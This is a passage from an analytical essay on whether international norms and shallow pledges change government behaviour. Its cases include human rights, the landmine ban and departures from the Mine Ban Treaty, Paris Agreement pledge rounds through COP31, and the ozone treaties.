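Ministers and officials might drop their opposition to a ban, as the companies that had already given up CFCs did. They may have come to think the ban is right, or they may be embarrassed to run the only country without one. Political scientists call a shared standard of how governments ought to behave a norm. If a shallow pledge leads a government to believe in a norm, the pledge may have an effect long after the campaigners have moved on. A government that believes in a norm behaves much like one that finds it convenient, so the best evidence comes from times when following the norm goes against the government's other interests.

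### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages in the spread of a norm. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly, because they want to belong, to look legitimate to their own citizens and to think well of themselves. Finally, people stop arguing about the norm, as they have about whether women should vote.

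Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely spreads quickly until about a third of the world's states have adopted it. Their best evidence is a statistical study of women's suffrage by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, who put the turning point at 1930, when twenty states had given women the vote. Before then, no country had done so without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations. Afterwards, some did so with no domestic pressure, and about 48 countries gave women the vote in the next twenty years.

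Between 1848, the year of the first American women's rights convention, and 1930, about one country every four years gave women the vote. After 1930 the rate was 2.4 a year, about ten times as high. If the count starts in 1893, when New Zealand became the first country to give women the vote, the rate rose only four or five times. Part of the rise came from newly independent states, such as India, that were writing new constitutions. The disappearance of domestic pressure is therefore better evidence for the theory than the speed.

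The campaign against anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, moved much faster. By May 1997 about 60 governments, roughly a third, supported a ban. France and Britain, which both produced mines, came to support one in the middle of that year, and more than 120 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa that December. But Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody had a theory of why tipping occurs or could predict when it would. They also note that some states matter more than others, since a ban loses much of its value if the main producers and users stay out. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty.

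Under the one-third rule, national net-zero targets had passed the tipping point by 2020, when 127 of 198 countries had one. Political parties in many of these countries still fight over the targets, so governments have adopted the norm widely without internalizing it. Benveniste and colleagues found that the goals in older environmental agreements had little apparent effect on reluctant governments, which are the ones a norm would need to change.

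### Governments trapped by their own words

The life cycle explains why governments adopt a norm better than why they obey it. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink proposed a "spiral model" of how a repressive government might come to respect human rights:

1. **Repression.** The government abuses its citizens, and few people abroad notice.
2. **Denial.** Campaigners publicize the abuses, and the government rejects the criticism as interference.
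3. **Tactical concessions.** To recover aid or quieten its critics, it frees some prisoners or signs a declaration.
4. **Prescriptive status.** It ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops disputing that the norm applies to it.
5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** Its police and soldiers follow the norm as a matter of routine.

A shallow pledge belongs in the third phase. A government that has endorsed human rights to please donors can no longer easily argue that the subject is nobody else's business. It has to argue instead about whether a particular prisoner was beaten, which its critics can check. Risse, Ropp and Sikkink call this self-entrapment. Ministers may also appoint officials to handle the complaints, and some of those officials may come to believe in the work.

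The evidence was a set of case studies of eleven countries, mostly in pairs from the same region. Countries such as Chile and South Africa went through most of the phases, while Tunisia and Indonesia had not got as far. However, in Chile and South Africa new governments eventually respected rights, after Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum and the white minority government lost power in an election. These cases therefore show more clearly that a norm can help replace rulers than that it can persuade them. The period also favoured the model, because the end of the Cold War removed support for many dictators.

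*The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), by the same three editors, acknowledged that their earlier work had said too little about why governments that commit to a norm often fail to comply. It restated the conditions that make compliance more likely: the state is a democracy, it controls its own territory, a few central officials can carry out the change, and the government is vulnerable to material pressure or cares about its standing abroad. A parliament can abolish the death penalty in one vote, but ending torture means changing how thousands of police officers behave. Cutting emissions is more like ending torture in this respect, because most emissions come from the decisions of very many people.

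Two chapters in the book describe countries that resisted. Katrin Kinzelbach found that China had grown strong enough to push back against criticism and promote its own account of human rights. Sikkink examined the United States, which ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994 and then authorized brutal interrogations after the attacks of September 2001. The original model did not allow for a democracy that reached the last phase and then regressed. The new conditions can account for both countries, since neither depended much on foreign approval. But with five conditions and only a few dozen cases, it is easy to explain any result afterwards.

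### Copying without conviction

The law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks think that governments often conform to norms without anyone persuading them. They call this acculturation in *How to Influence States* (2004) and their book *Socializing States* (2013). An acculturated government does what its peers do because being the exception is uncomfortable, whereas a persuaded one has considered the norm and agrees with it.

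Goodman and Jinks rely mostly on sociologists who study why very different countries have such similar institutions. They could also draw on Martha Finnemore's 1993 article on science policy. Few governments had an office for science policy in the mid-1950s, but dozens did by the mid-1970s. Poor countries with hardly any scientists set up offices at about the same time as rich ones, after UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, began to promote them. If governments had set up these offices because they needed them, countries with many scientists should have gone first. Finnemore and Sikkink cite similar research by Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman, who argue that developing countries may buy advanced weapons for status rather than for fighting.

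These studies provide good evidence against local need as the explanation, but weaker evidence against learning. A minister who sees thirty countries set up a science office may reasonably conclude that it is useful. The three accounts do lead to different predictions on other points.

| Account | Why governments follow the norm | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | Persuasion, then pressure to conform, then habit | Slow adoption under domestic pressure, fast adoption without it, then no more debate |
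| Spiral model | Critics hold them to concessions they made for show | Conduct improves some years after insincere promises, where pressure continues |
| Acculturation | They want to resemble their peers | Similar laws and offices in very different countries, with conduct lagging, and reversals when peers reverse |

### Chinese officials in security institutions

Almost all this evidence concerns what governments do, and researchers infer from it what officials think. In *Social States* (2008), a study of Chinese diplomats, soldiers and arms control experts between 1980 and 2000, Alastair Iain Johnston tried to observe directly whether officials changed their minds. He concentrated on security, where governments should be hardest to persuade, and on decisions China made without being offered a reward or threatened with a penalty. He interviewed officials and compared what they wrote before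 and after years of international meetings.

Johnston distinguishes three processes. The first is mimicking. Chinese delegates new to disarmament talks in Geneva copied other delegations' procedures because they needed some way to operate. The second is social influence. In 1996 China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, although this made it harder to modernize its small arsenal. Johnston attributes the signature largely to the leadership's wish not to look like the spoiler, especially to developing countries. The third is persuasion, which he found among foreign ministry officials who attended the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue run by Southeast Asian governments. They arrived suspicious that the United States would use the forum against China, and some ended up arguing in Beijing for such dialogues.

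This is the most direct evidence that taking part in an institution can change officials' minds. But the group was small, and the foreign ministry may have chosen people who already liked this kind of work. The officials also had limited power. China has announced no nuclear test since July 1996, but it has never ratified the treaty.

### Adopting the offices but not the conduct

Sociologists use the term decoupling for copying that stops at appearances. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in a 1977 article on schools, companies and other organizations, which set up the departments and procedures that outsiders expect while their staff go on working as before. Decoupling is one explanation for the "empty promises" that Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found. Tunisia, for example, ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988, and its president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, set up a human rights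 committee in 1991, but his police went on torturing prisoners until a revolution overthrew him in 2011.

In 1991 nobody could have been certain that Tunisia was decoupled. A government in the early stages of internalizing a norm also has a new office, a ratified treaty and brutal police. Several kinds of evidence can separate the two over time:

| Evidence | Slow internalization | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
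| Conduct over ten years or so | Improves, if unevenly | Stays the same |
| Officials who break the rule | Superiors increasingly punish them | Superiors protect or promote them |
| The new office | Gains staff, money and power over other ministries | Writes reports for foreigners |
| Missed targets | The government changes the policy | The government changes the measure |
| Unannounced inspections | Find much the same as announced ones | Find much worse |

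China's revision of its carbon intensity figures fits the right-hand column of the table's fourth row, while its decision to grade provincial leaders on carbon intensity goals fits the left-hand column of the third. Official statistics can mislead in both directions. For example, a ministry that starts recording abuses honestly will seem to have more of them. Researchers also need to say in advance how long internalization should take, because otherwise they can describe any failure as unfinished progress.

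### American policy on landmines

A government that follows a treaty it has never joined offers an unusual test of a norm's influence, because no legal duty explains its behaviour. The United States championed a ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, then refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty because it wanted to keep mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink saw evidence of a norm even in the refusal, since American officials would otherwise have had no need to justify the Korean mines. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister who led the negotiations, recalls that the United States clearly committed to honouring "90 per cent" of the treaty's standards (BNN Bloomberg's *Ukraine and five other countries leaving Canada-led treaty that banned landmines* (2025)).

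Later presidents kept changing the policy:

| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | Gave up anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula |
| January 2020 | Trump | Cancelled Obama's limits |
| June 2022 | Biden | Restored them |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, twice |
| December 2025 | Trump | Removed all geographic limits and let regional commanders authorize use |

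According to Army Technology, Obama's policy had also included a promise not to help other countries use or acquire the mines. *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, a congressional briefing, describes Biden's policy as aligning the United States with key provisions of the treaty everywhere except Korea.

American conduct was much steadier than these announcements. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It produced no new ones, until 2024 transferred none that the treaty prohibits, and gave more money than any other country to clear them. This held even when the president's policy allowed more. Commanders may have come to regard the mines as unacceptable, or they may have had little use for them, since mines are best for holding a line against a large army and American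 forces spent those years mostly fighting insurgents and moving around.

When Ukraine needed to slow Russian infantry, the Biden administration set aside its own ban on landmine transfers. It approved a second batch within twelve days, despite widespread criticism, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. Biden had restored the limits himself, so a change of party does not explain the exception. American restraint seems to have depended at least partly on not needing the mines.

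Part of the norm has survived, however. In a December 2025 memo, Pete Hegseth praised mines as a "force multiplier" but kept the commitment not to use persistent ones, which stay dangerous indefinitely (Department of War, 2025). Every mine that American forces activate must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that disables it. This commitment has lasted through every change of president since George W. Bush's administration announced it in 2004. It is also much easier to keep than a full ban, because persistent mines endanger the army that lays them and the commitment still allows self-destructing anti-personnel mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits.

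It is unclear whether American forces have used anti-personnel mines since the memo. In March 2026, images from the Iranian city of Shiraz appeared to show mines from the American Gator system, which can scatter anti-personnel and anti-tank mines together. The experts quoted in Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) identified only anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not cover, though one said that other mines might not have been found.

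### Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty

Countries that had joined the treaty faced a harder test after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five governments gave the required six months' notice between June and August, and by early 2026 they had become the first countries to leave the treaty.

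According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. Finland had destroyed about a million after joining the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012.

Ukraine, which cannot lawfully withdraw during a war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including some dropped by drones. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists Ukraine and Greece as still holding prohibited stockpiles. But 157 of the 162 members report having none, and 94 countries have destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines. Most members therefore did more than sign the treaty to look humane, though many had few mines or no likely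 use for them.

The five countries that left all feared Russia and decided within weeks of one another. Acculturation could explain the timing, since leaving is less embarrassing when others leave too, but the common threat would explain it equally well. Norway is a partial comparison, because it also borders Russia but decided to stay. Norway had helped to lead the original campaign and hosted the final negotiations, whereas Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, so Norwegian officials may have been more attached to the ban. But Norway may also have felt less threatened, since its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300.

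### Surviving a change of government

If a government has internalized a norm, its successors should keep to it even if they belong to another party. Recent cases divide roughly like this:

| Country | New government | Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | May 2025 | Climate neutrality by 2045 | Kept |
| South Korea | June 2025 | Carbon neutrality by 2050 | Kept, with a new target for 2035 |
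| Lebanon | February 2025 | None on landmines | Joined the Mine Ban Treaty in May 2026 |
| United States | January 2025 | Membership of the Paris Agreement | Withdrew |
| United States | January 2025 | Landmine policy | Dropped most limits and kept the ban on persistent mines |

South Korea's climate goal has survived changes of government from left to right and back. Moon Jae-in made the promise in 2020. His conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, kept it, along with the target of a 40 percent cut by 2030, but reduced the share of the cut that industry had to make. Lee Jae-myung's government then promised a cut of 53 to 61 percent by 2035. Both sides appear to accept the norm, but a climate law, a constitutional court ruling that requires interim targets, and the European carbon charge on steelmakers also give governments reasons to keep the goal. Germany's Christian Democrats, who returned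 to power in 2025, had already voted for the 2045 target in 2021. In both countries the commitment might have survived even if nobody in the new government believed in it.

Lebanon shows that a change of government can also lead a country to accept a norm. Its governments had shown interest in the Mine Ban Treaty since the early 2000s but cited the security situation as a reason to wait. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) emphasizes that the cabinet formed in February 2025 approved joining during an armed conflict. But Lebanon had less to give up than Finland and more to gain, because it had never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and mines and other explosive remnants had killed at least 167 people there in ten years.

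Finland and Poland show why a change of government is too easy a test by itself. Both countries stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty through changes of government in 2015 and 2023, and Finland also did so in 2019. In 2025 Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, with most of the opposition in favour. A researcher who had applied the test in early 2024 would have concluded that both countries had internalized the ban, but neither had yet faced a decision in which keeping it seemed to put the country's defence at risk.

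## Repeated rounds of pledges under the Paris Agreement

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement knew that the 2015 pledges fell well short of its temperature goals, so they wanted the agreement to require more over time. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, has required the same thing of its members since it took effect in 1999. The Paris negotiators relied on a ratchet, in which each new pledge is meant to be more ambitious than the last. If the ratchet works, a weak first pledge does little harm, because later ones will be stronger.

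### The five-year cycle

Governments have agreed to submit a new NDC every five years, nine to twelve months before the climate conference that takes up the new round, so that others have time to study the plans. Under the agreement, each NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The drafters used "shall", the usual treaty word for a binding obligation, for the duty to submit an NDC, but the weaker "will" for the duty to strengthen it. The ICJ nevertheless treated progression as an obligation in 2025, though nobody can penalize a government that ignores it.

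Between rounds of pledges, the parties assess their combined efforts in a global stocktake. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023, when governments called for tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and transitioning away from fossil fuels. The next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, two years before the next NDCs. A stocktake covers only the total, so the parties can find that total too low without telling any particular government to do more. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, report that only a third of the new plans submitted by the end of September 2025 supported moving away from fossil fuels.

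Progression is also hard to check. In 2015 Brazil aimed to cut its emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Its 2020 update kept the 43 percent but used a newer estimate of 2005 emissions, 2.8 billion tonnes instead of 2.1 billion. This raised the emissions allowed in 2030 from 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Young Brazilians sued, and a new government restored the original 2030 level in 2023.

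### Three rounds in numbers

Governments have become slower to submit.

| Round | Parties that submitted in time | Parties that had submitted later |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 147 by 1 October 2015, the cut-off for the UN's first count | 187 by mid-December 2015 |
| 2020–21 | 75 by the end of 2020 | 143 by October 2021 |
| 2025 | About 5% by February 2025 | 154 by the end of August 2026 |

The pandemic caused some of the delay in 2020, when the UN postponed that year's conference. In 2025 some governments may have been waiting to see what the United States would do under Donald Trump. The 154 parties in the last row sent 127 plans because the European Union submits one for all its members, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026).

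The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year what the pledges would achieve. The table compares four of its reports. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which counts other gases by how much warming they cause.

| UNEP report | Emissions in 2030 if governments keep their pledges | Warming if governments keep their pledges | Warming under current policies |
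|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 54–56 | 3–3.5°C | Just below 4°C |
| 2021 | 50–52 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 51–53 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 54–55 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary, puts emissions in 2030 at 5 to 8 percent below the 58.4 billion tonnes of 2025. The cut of 11 to 15 percent expected by 2035 would bring emissions down to 50 to 52 billion tonnes.

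Forecasts for 2035 have also worsened. In 2025 UNEP expected the pledges to bring emissions 12 to 15 percent below their 2019 level, or 9 to 11 percent without the American pledge. The UNFCCC secretariat, which counted the pledges submitted by August 2026, expects a cut of only 6 percent, or 9 percent if poorer countries get the help that some of their pledges depend on. A year earlier it had estimated 10 percent, but according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026), that estimate included the United States and relied on modelling for the many pledges that had not yet arrived.

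Most of the improvement since 2015 had therefore come by 2021. Long-term promises have made little difference since then. In 2021, UNEP projected 2.2°C of warming if governments also met their net-zero targets (The Brussels Times, *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*, 2026). On the same assumption, it now projects about 2.1°C. Climate Action Tracker, which makes its own estimates, concludes that the 2025 round of pledges brought no meaningful improvement and that climate action has stalled for five years.

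### What brought the forecasts down

A lower forecast may reflect new pledges, cheaper technology or a change in forecasting method. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) allows a rough separation of these causes for one year. It lowered its estimate of warming under the pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. Tandon and Keating attribute 0.2°C of this fall to new policies and pledges and 0.1°C to changes of method, and note that the American withdrawal would reverse another 0.1°C. That leaves about 0.1°C from the new policies and pledges of all other governments combined. UNEP concluded that the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle".

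The estimate then rose back to 2.6°C in 2026. UNEP attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and revised figures for past emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The withdrawal accounted for nearly 0.2°F (about 0.1°C) of the increase. Climate Action Tracker puts its effect at 0.06 to 0.07°C.

Changes in method may matter even more for the estimate under current policies, which fell from 3.1 to 2.8°C between UNEP's 2024 and 2025 reports. But the 2025 report projected slightly higher emissions in 2030 and only slightly lower emissions in 2035. If an estimate can change by 0.3°C in a year without much change in expected emissions, we can learn very little from a difference of 0.1°C between two rounds.

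Cheaper technology probably explains much of the improvement in forecasts since 2015. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios assumed, and renewable capacity as a whole three times faster, according to Mail & Guardian. Falling prices would have lowered the forecasts even if no government had submitted an NDC. But government policies sped up some of this growth. UNEP's review of more than 220 policy evaluations found that electricity policies cut the sector's emissions by an average of 9 percent compared with having no such policy. The evaluations are good evidence that the policies work, but they don't show whether governments adopted them because of Paris.

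The difference between the two estimates of warming in the table shows how much more warming the pledges would prevent than existing policies. It was roughly half a degree or more in 2015 and is now 0.2°C. It seems to have shrunk both because policies caught up with the pledges, which would be a success for the agreement, and because governments stopped promising much beyond what they already do. UNEP expects China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey to meet their 2030 targets with current policies, and Mexico is the only member of the Group of Twenty (G20) large economies to have strengthened its 2030 target in the latest round.

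### Why governments might promise too little

The economist Bård Harstad modelled this kind of bargaining in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2023). Each government proposes its own contribution, and then all must accept the whole set. If any government refuses, they start again after a delay. Every government would like to reduce its own pledge, because the others might accept the package anyway. But it doesn't know how impatient the others are, and a patient government might refuse the package over even a small cut.

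In Harstad's solution, each government gives some weight, w, to the other governments' interests when it chooses its pledge. The weight is larger when others are more likely to be patient enough to refuse. Suppose that n identical countries each gain 1 for every unit of emissions that any of them cuts, and that cutting x units costs a country x²/2. Each then pledges

x = 1 + w(n − 1)

With ten countries and a weight of zero, each country pledges 1 unit, the same as it would with no agreement. With a weight of 1, each pledges 10, which is best for the group. If every degree of impatience from zero to some maximum is equally likely, the weight is one half and each pledges 5.5.

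Harstad thinks that pledge and review produces smaller contributions than ordinary treaty bargaining but attracts more countries, which would fit the move from Kyoto to Paris. In the same example, if countries can stay out and cut 1 unit each, an agreement with a weight of 1 has only three members, because a fourth would do better by staying out. With a weight of one half, it has five. Members cut 3 units each in both cases, so total cuts rise from 16 to 20. Total cuts would be 100 if all ten countries joined and did what was best for the group.

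The model depends on each government being able to reject the others' pledges. That was roughly true in 2015, when most governments submitted their plans before they adopted the agreement. Now no government can reject another's NDC. A government could respond to a weak NDC by weakening its own or by leaving the agreement, but hardly any have. If no government will retaliate, the weight falls to zero, and each government pledges what it would have done alone.

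Vegard Tørstad and Vegard Wiborg, in *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges* (2024), argue that uncertainty and the fear of non-compliance make governments less ambitious. A government may fear that others won't deliver, or that it will miss its own target. Suppose a government thinks it could cut emissions by anywhere from 20 to 40 percent, with every figure in that range equally likely. Each extra percentage point in its pledge brings one unit of praise, and each point by which it falls short brings four units of embarrassment. It should add points only while the chance of missing the target is below one in four, so it pledges 25 percent, although on average it would achieve 30. If it could narrow the range to 25 to 35 percent, it would pledge 27.5. If the penalty were two units instead of four, it would pledge 30.

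In Harstad's model, governments pledge more when they are unsure whether others will accept a weak pledge. Tørstad and Wiborg argue that uncertainty about whether governments will keep their pledges leads to lower pledges. This second kind of uncertainty probably matters more under the Paris Agreement, because nobody can reject a pledge but many governments may miss theirs.

The expectation that each pledge will exceed the last can also hold pledges down. Soviet factory managers who beat one year's quota got a higher one the next, so they learned to limit output. Governments have a similar reason to start with a weak NDC and strengthen it slowly.

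### Review in the laboratory

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the value of review in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Participants played in small groups for real money, which they could keep or contribute to benefit the whole group. Each player earned more by contributing little, although the group earned the most if everyone contributed a lot. In a typical game of this kind, a euro contributed might return 40 cents to each of five players, so the giver loses 60 cents while the group as a whole gains a euro.

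Each group set a collective target, its members announced individual pledges, and then they decided how much to contribute. The target and pledges were not binding. Some groups also had a review in which members could assess one another. These groups set higher targets and pledged more but contributed hardly any more, so judging the review by pledges alone would overstate its effect.

The experiment is a fair test of whether embarrassment in front of peers is enough to make people give more. It provides little evidence about domestic mobilization or learning, because it leaves out voters, campaigners and courts, and the participants could not learn cheaper methods from one another. On the other hand, real reviewers have less freedom than the participants had, because the Paris rules forbid them to judge whether an NDC is adequate.

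Real pledges have also moved further than policies. In 2025 UNEP expected current policies to leave 2030 emissions 5 to 7 billion tonnes above the level pledged in the NDCs. UNEP's 2026 report shows a smaller gap, but mainly because it no longer counts the American pledge. Mail & Guardian reports that governments have otherwise made little overall progress in aligning their policies with their pledges.

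### The American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it three months later. The second took effect in January 2026. According to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026), the Trump administration is also working to withdraw from UN climate work altogether, and told UNEP that it "does not endorse or agree with" the 2026 report.

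The formal American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had more effect on how UNEP counts pledges than on the climate. Biden had pledged to cut emissions to 50 to 52 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, and later to 61 to 66 percent below it by 2035. When those pledges lapsed, the forecast of warming under all pledges rose, but the forecast under current policies stayed at 2.8°C. By then the Trump administration had already abandoned the policies meant to meet the pledges. Tandon and Keating report that these policy reversals had added about a billion tonnes to UNEP's estimate of American emissions in 2030.

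American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered. Johan Rockström, who directs a climate research institute in Potsdam, told the Associated Press that other governments make less effort when the largest historical emitter does little. That may be true of their policies, but few have followed the United States out of the pledge system. Argentina and Saudi Arabia are the only other G20 members without a new plan containing a target for 2035.

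### The conference in Antalya

Turkey hosted COP31, the annual UN climate conference, in Antalya in November 2026, and an Australian minister led the negotiations. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without a cover decision, the document in which governments set out their main political conclusions. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed text, called the Antalya Pact, in the final hours. The text contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels.

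In *‘Antalya Pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) instead blame the European Union for the failure. Writing for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, they report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and that groups containing more than a hundred developing countries did not support this. Many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. On either account, the governments asking for stronger language preferred no text to a weak one.

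Governments also failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, meaning what a pledge should contain and how it should present its target. This failure drew less notice but was probably more important for the ratchet, because common rules would make it easier to tell whether a new pledge goes further than the old one. Governments had already put off the question in 2018 and 2024, and under the conference's rules it now carries over to the next session.

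Governments adopted many other decisions in Antalya, including one on support for workers and communities affected by the move to clean energy. Outside the formal negotiations, around 80 countries also promised to work towards getting 35 percent of the world's final energy from electricity by 2035. Simon Stiell, who heads the UNFCCC secretariat, said there was "scope to improve, modernise and reform" the UN climate process.

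### Comparing the second and third rounds

Defenders of the agreement can say that it has survived the departure of a major emitter that never joined Kyoto, and that most of the remaining parties still submit new pledges. UNEP calls the agreement "pivotal" in lowering the expected temperature, and compares today's forecasts with the almost 4°C expected under the policies of 2015. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of Paris from any effect of cheaper solar panels and new methods. UNEP is also part of the UN system that produced the agreement.

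The 2020–21 round offers better evidence that the cycle can influence governments. In December 2020 the European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40 percent cut to a 55 percent cut. Within a few months Japan raised its target from 26 to 46 percent, and Canada from 30 to between 40 and 45 percent. UNEP estimated in 2021 that new pledges had lowered expected 2030 emissions by 7.5 percent compared with the previous round. Because so many governments acted at about the same time, the deadline and the approaching Glasgow conference probably affected at least when they announced decisions they were already considering.

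The new targets in those months also had other causes. Biden had just taken office and announced the new American target at a summit he hosted in April 2021, where Japan and Canada announced theirs. The European Union had been working on its target since 2019 as part of a wider plan for its economy.

The 2025 round had the same deadlines and rule on progression, but no newly elected American president was pressing for higher targets. Most governments were late. Tandon and Keating report that by September 2025 only 13 countries, with less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated their targets for 2030. The new pledges narrowed UNEP's estimated shortfall for 2035 by 4 to 6 billion tonnes, though revised policy estimates may account for part of that.

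The third round of pledges was the first to follow a global stocktake, which was supposed to lead governments to raise their ambition. The largest increase in ambition came in the second round, before any stocktake had taken place.

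## Framework conventions followed by stricter protocols

The Paris Agreement relies on governments to strengthen their own pledges in each round. Environmental diplomats have an older method, the framework convention, which creates a secretariat and regular meetings where governments can negotiate stricter protocols. Each government decides separately whether to join a protocol. Supporters hope that a convention that requires almost nothing will lead its members to accept expensive duties some years later.

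### Why a shallow start might help

After the Copenhagen conference, some people who had wanted a binding climate treaty began to favour a gradual approach. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, explained why this might work. Governments often disagree at first about whether a problem exists, and joint research can settle the question. Voluntary rules let them find out what is practical. For example, guidelines from the 1980s on exporting dangerous chemicals and pesticides became a binding treaty in 1998. Governments also need time to trust an institution. By 1970, twenty years after the first governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights, the court that enforces it had issued only nine judgments, and many governments still didn't accept its authority. By 2010 all of them did, and it was issuing more than 1,500 a year.

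Bodansky and Diringer add that this growth isn't inevitable and that regimes sometimes go backwards. They recommended a gradual approach to climate change because it seemed politically possible, but warned that it might be too slow. Most of their examples are regimes that did deepen, so they don't show how often a regime that starts shallow fails to deepen.

A shallow convention may also have had no effect on the stricter treaty that followed it. The convention contributed only if some governments that were reluctant when they signed it changed their position partly because of it.

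### The ozone treaties

By the early 1980s the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries had banned or cut back aerosol sprays containing CFCs, and they wanted others to do the same. The European Community offered a limit on production capacity instead, and its producers already had capacity to spare. Each side was proposing a rule that would cost it almost nothing. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits at all. According to Benveniste and colleagues, both sides understood it as a symbolic victory. Later steps went much further:

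| Year | Step | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and exchange of information |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A 50% cut in the main CFCs from 1998 |
| 1990 | London | A ban on the main CFCs from 2000, and a fund to help developing countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | The ban brought forward to 1996, and limits on HCFCs, which were replacing CFCs |
| 2007 | Montreal | A faster end to HCFCs |
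| 2016 | Kigali | Cuts of 80–85% by the late 2040s in HFCs, which were replacing HCFCs |

The bans applied first to rich countries, and developing countries had about ten more years to meet them.

The Vienna Convention's institutions can't have contributed much to the Montreal Protocol, because the convention took effect only in 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol. The convention also lacked wide membership at the start, with fewer than thirty signatories. Its main contribution was probably a resolution, passed at the conference that adopted it, asking the United Nations Environment Programme to hold workshops and resume talks on a protocol. At the workshops in 1986, American and European experts could compare their forecasts away from the formal negotiations. But the programme had been organizing talks on ozone for years and might have continued without a convention.

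Two months after the Vienna conference, British researchers reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The discovery added urgency, but it did not settle the argument because nobody had yet proved the cause when governments met in Montreal. The American government relied on another estimate, that CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, would keep building up in the air unless production fell by about 85 percent. It proposed an eventual cut of 95 percent, other governments suggested a freeze, and they compromised on 50 percent.

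In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already fallen worldwide, sooner and by more than models had predicted. Britain then changed its position. In December 1987 it had led the opposition within the European Community to a CFC phase-out, and in June 1988 its officials still lobbied against compulsory labels on spray cans. In March 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government hosted a conference of more than 120 countries on saving the ozone layer.

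Benveniste and colleagues think the treaties may have helped campaigners bring about this change. British groups organized boycotts of CFC sprays after the panel reported. The London conference supported a ban as the "ultimate objective", a phrase from the Montreal Protocol's preamble. But Americans and Scandinavians had boycotted sprays about fifteen years earlier, when there was no ozone treaty to cite. Diplomats often borrow phrases from earlier texts, and the panel's findings would have given campaigners a strong case anyway.

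The United States also had a commercial reason to want a strict protocol. Its companies had already stopped using CFCs in sprays, so any further cut would affect refrigeration and electronics, where CFCs were harder to replace. European countries could have met a 50 percent target just by ending CFC use in sprays. A near-total phase-out would impose similar costs on both sides and create a market for substitutes.

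Researchers disagree about whether American companies already had those substitutes. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that producers such as DuPont had developed acceptable substitutes quickly, which gave them a reason to lobby for a treaty. Benveniste and colleagues reject this account of DuPont's position and say that cheap industrial substitutes were not widely available when governments made the main commitments. If they are right, the expectation of strict rules helped produce the substitutes, and we should not treat them as a separate cause of the treaty.

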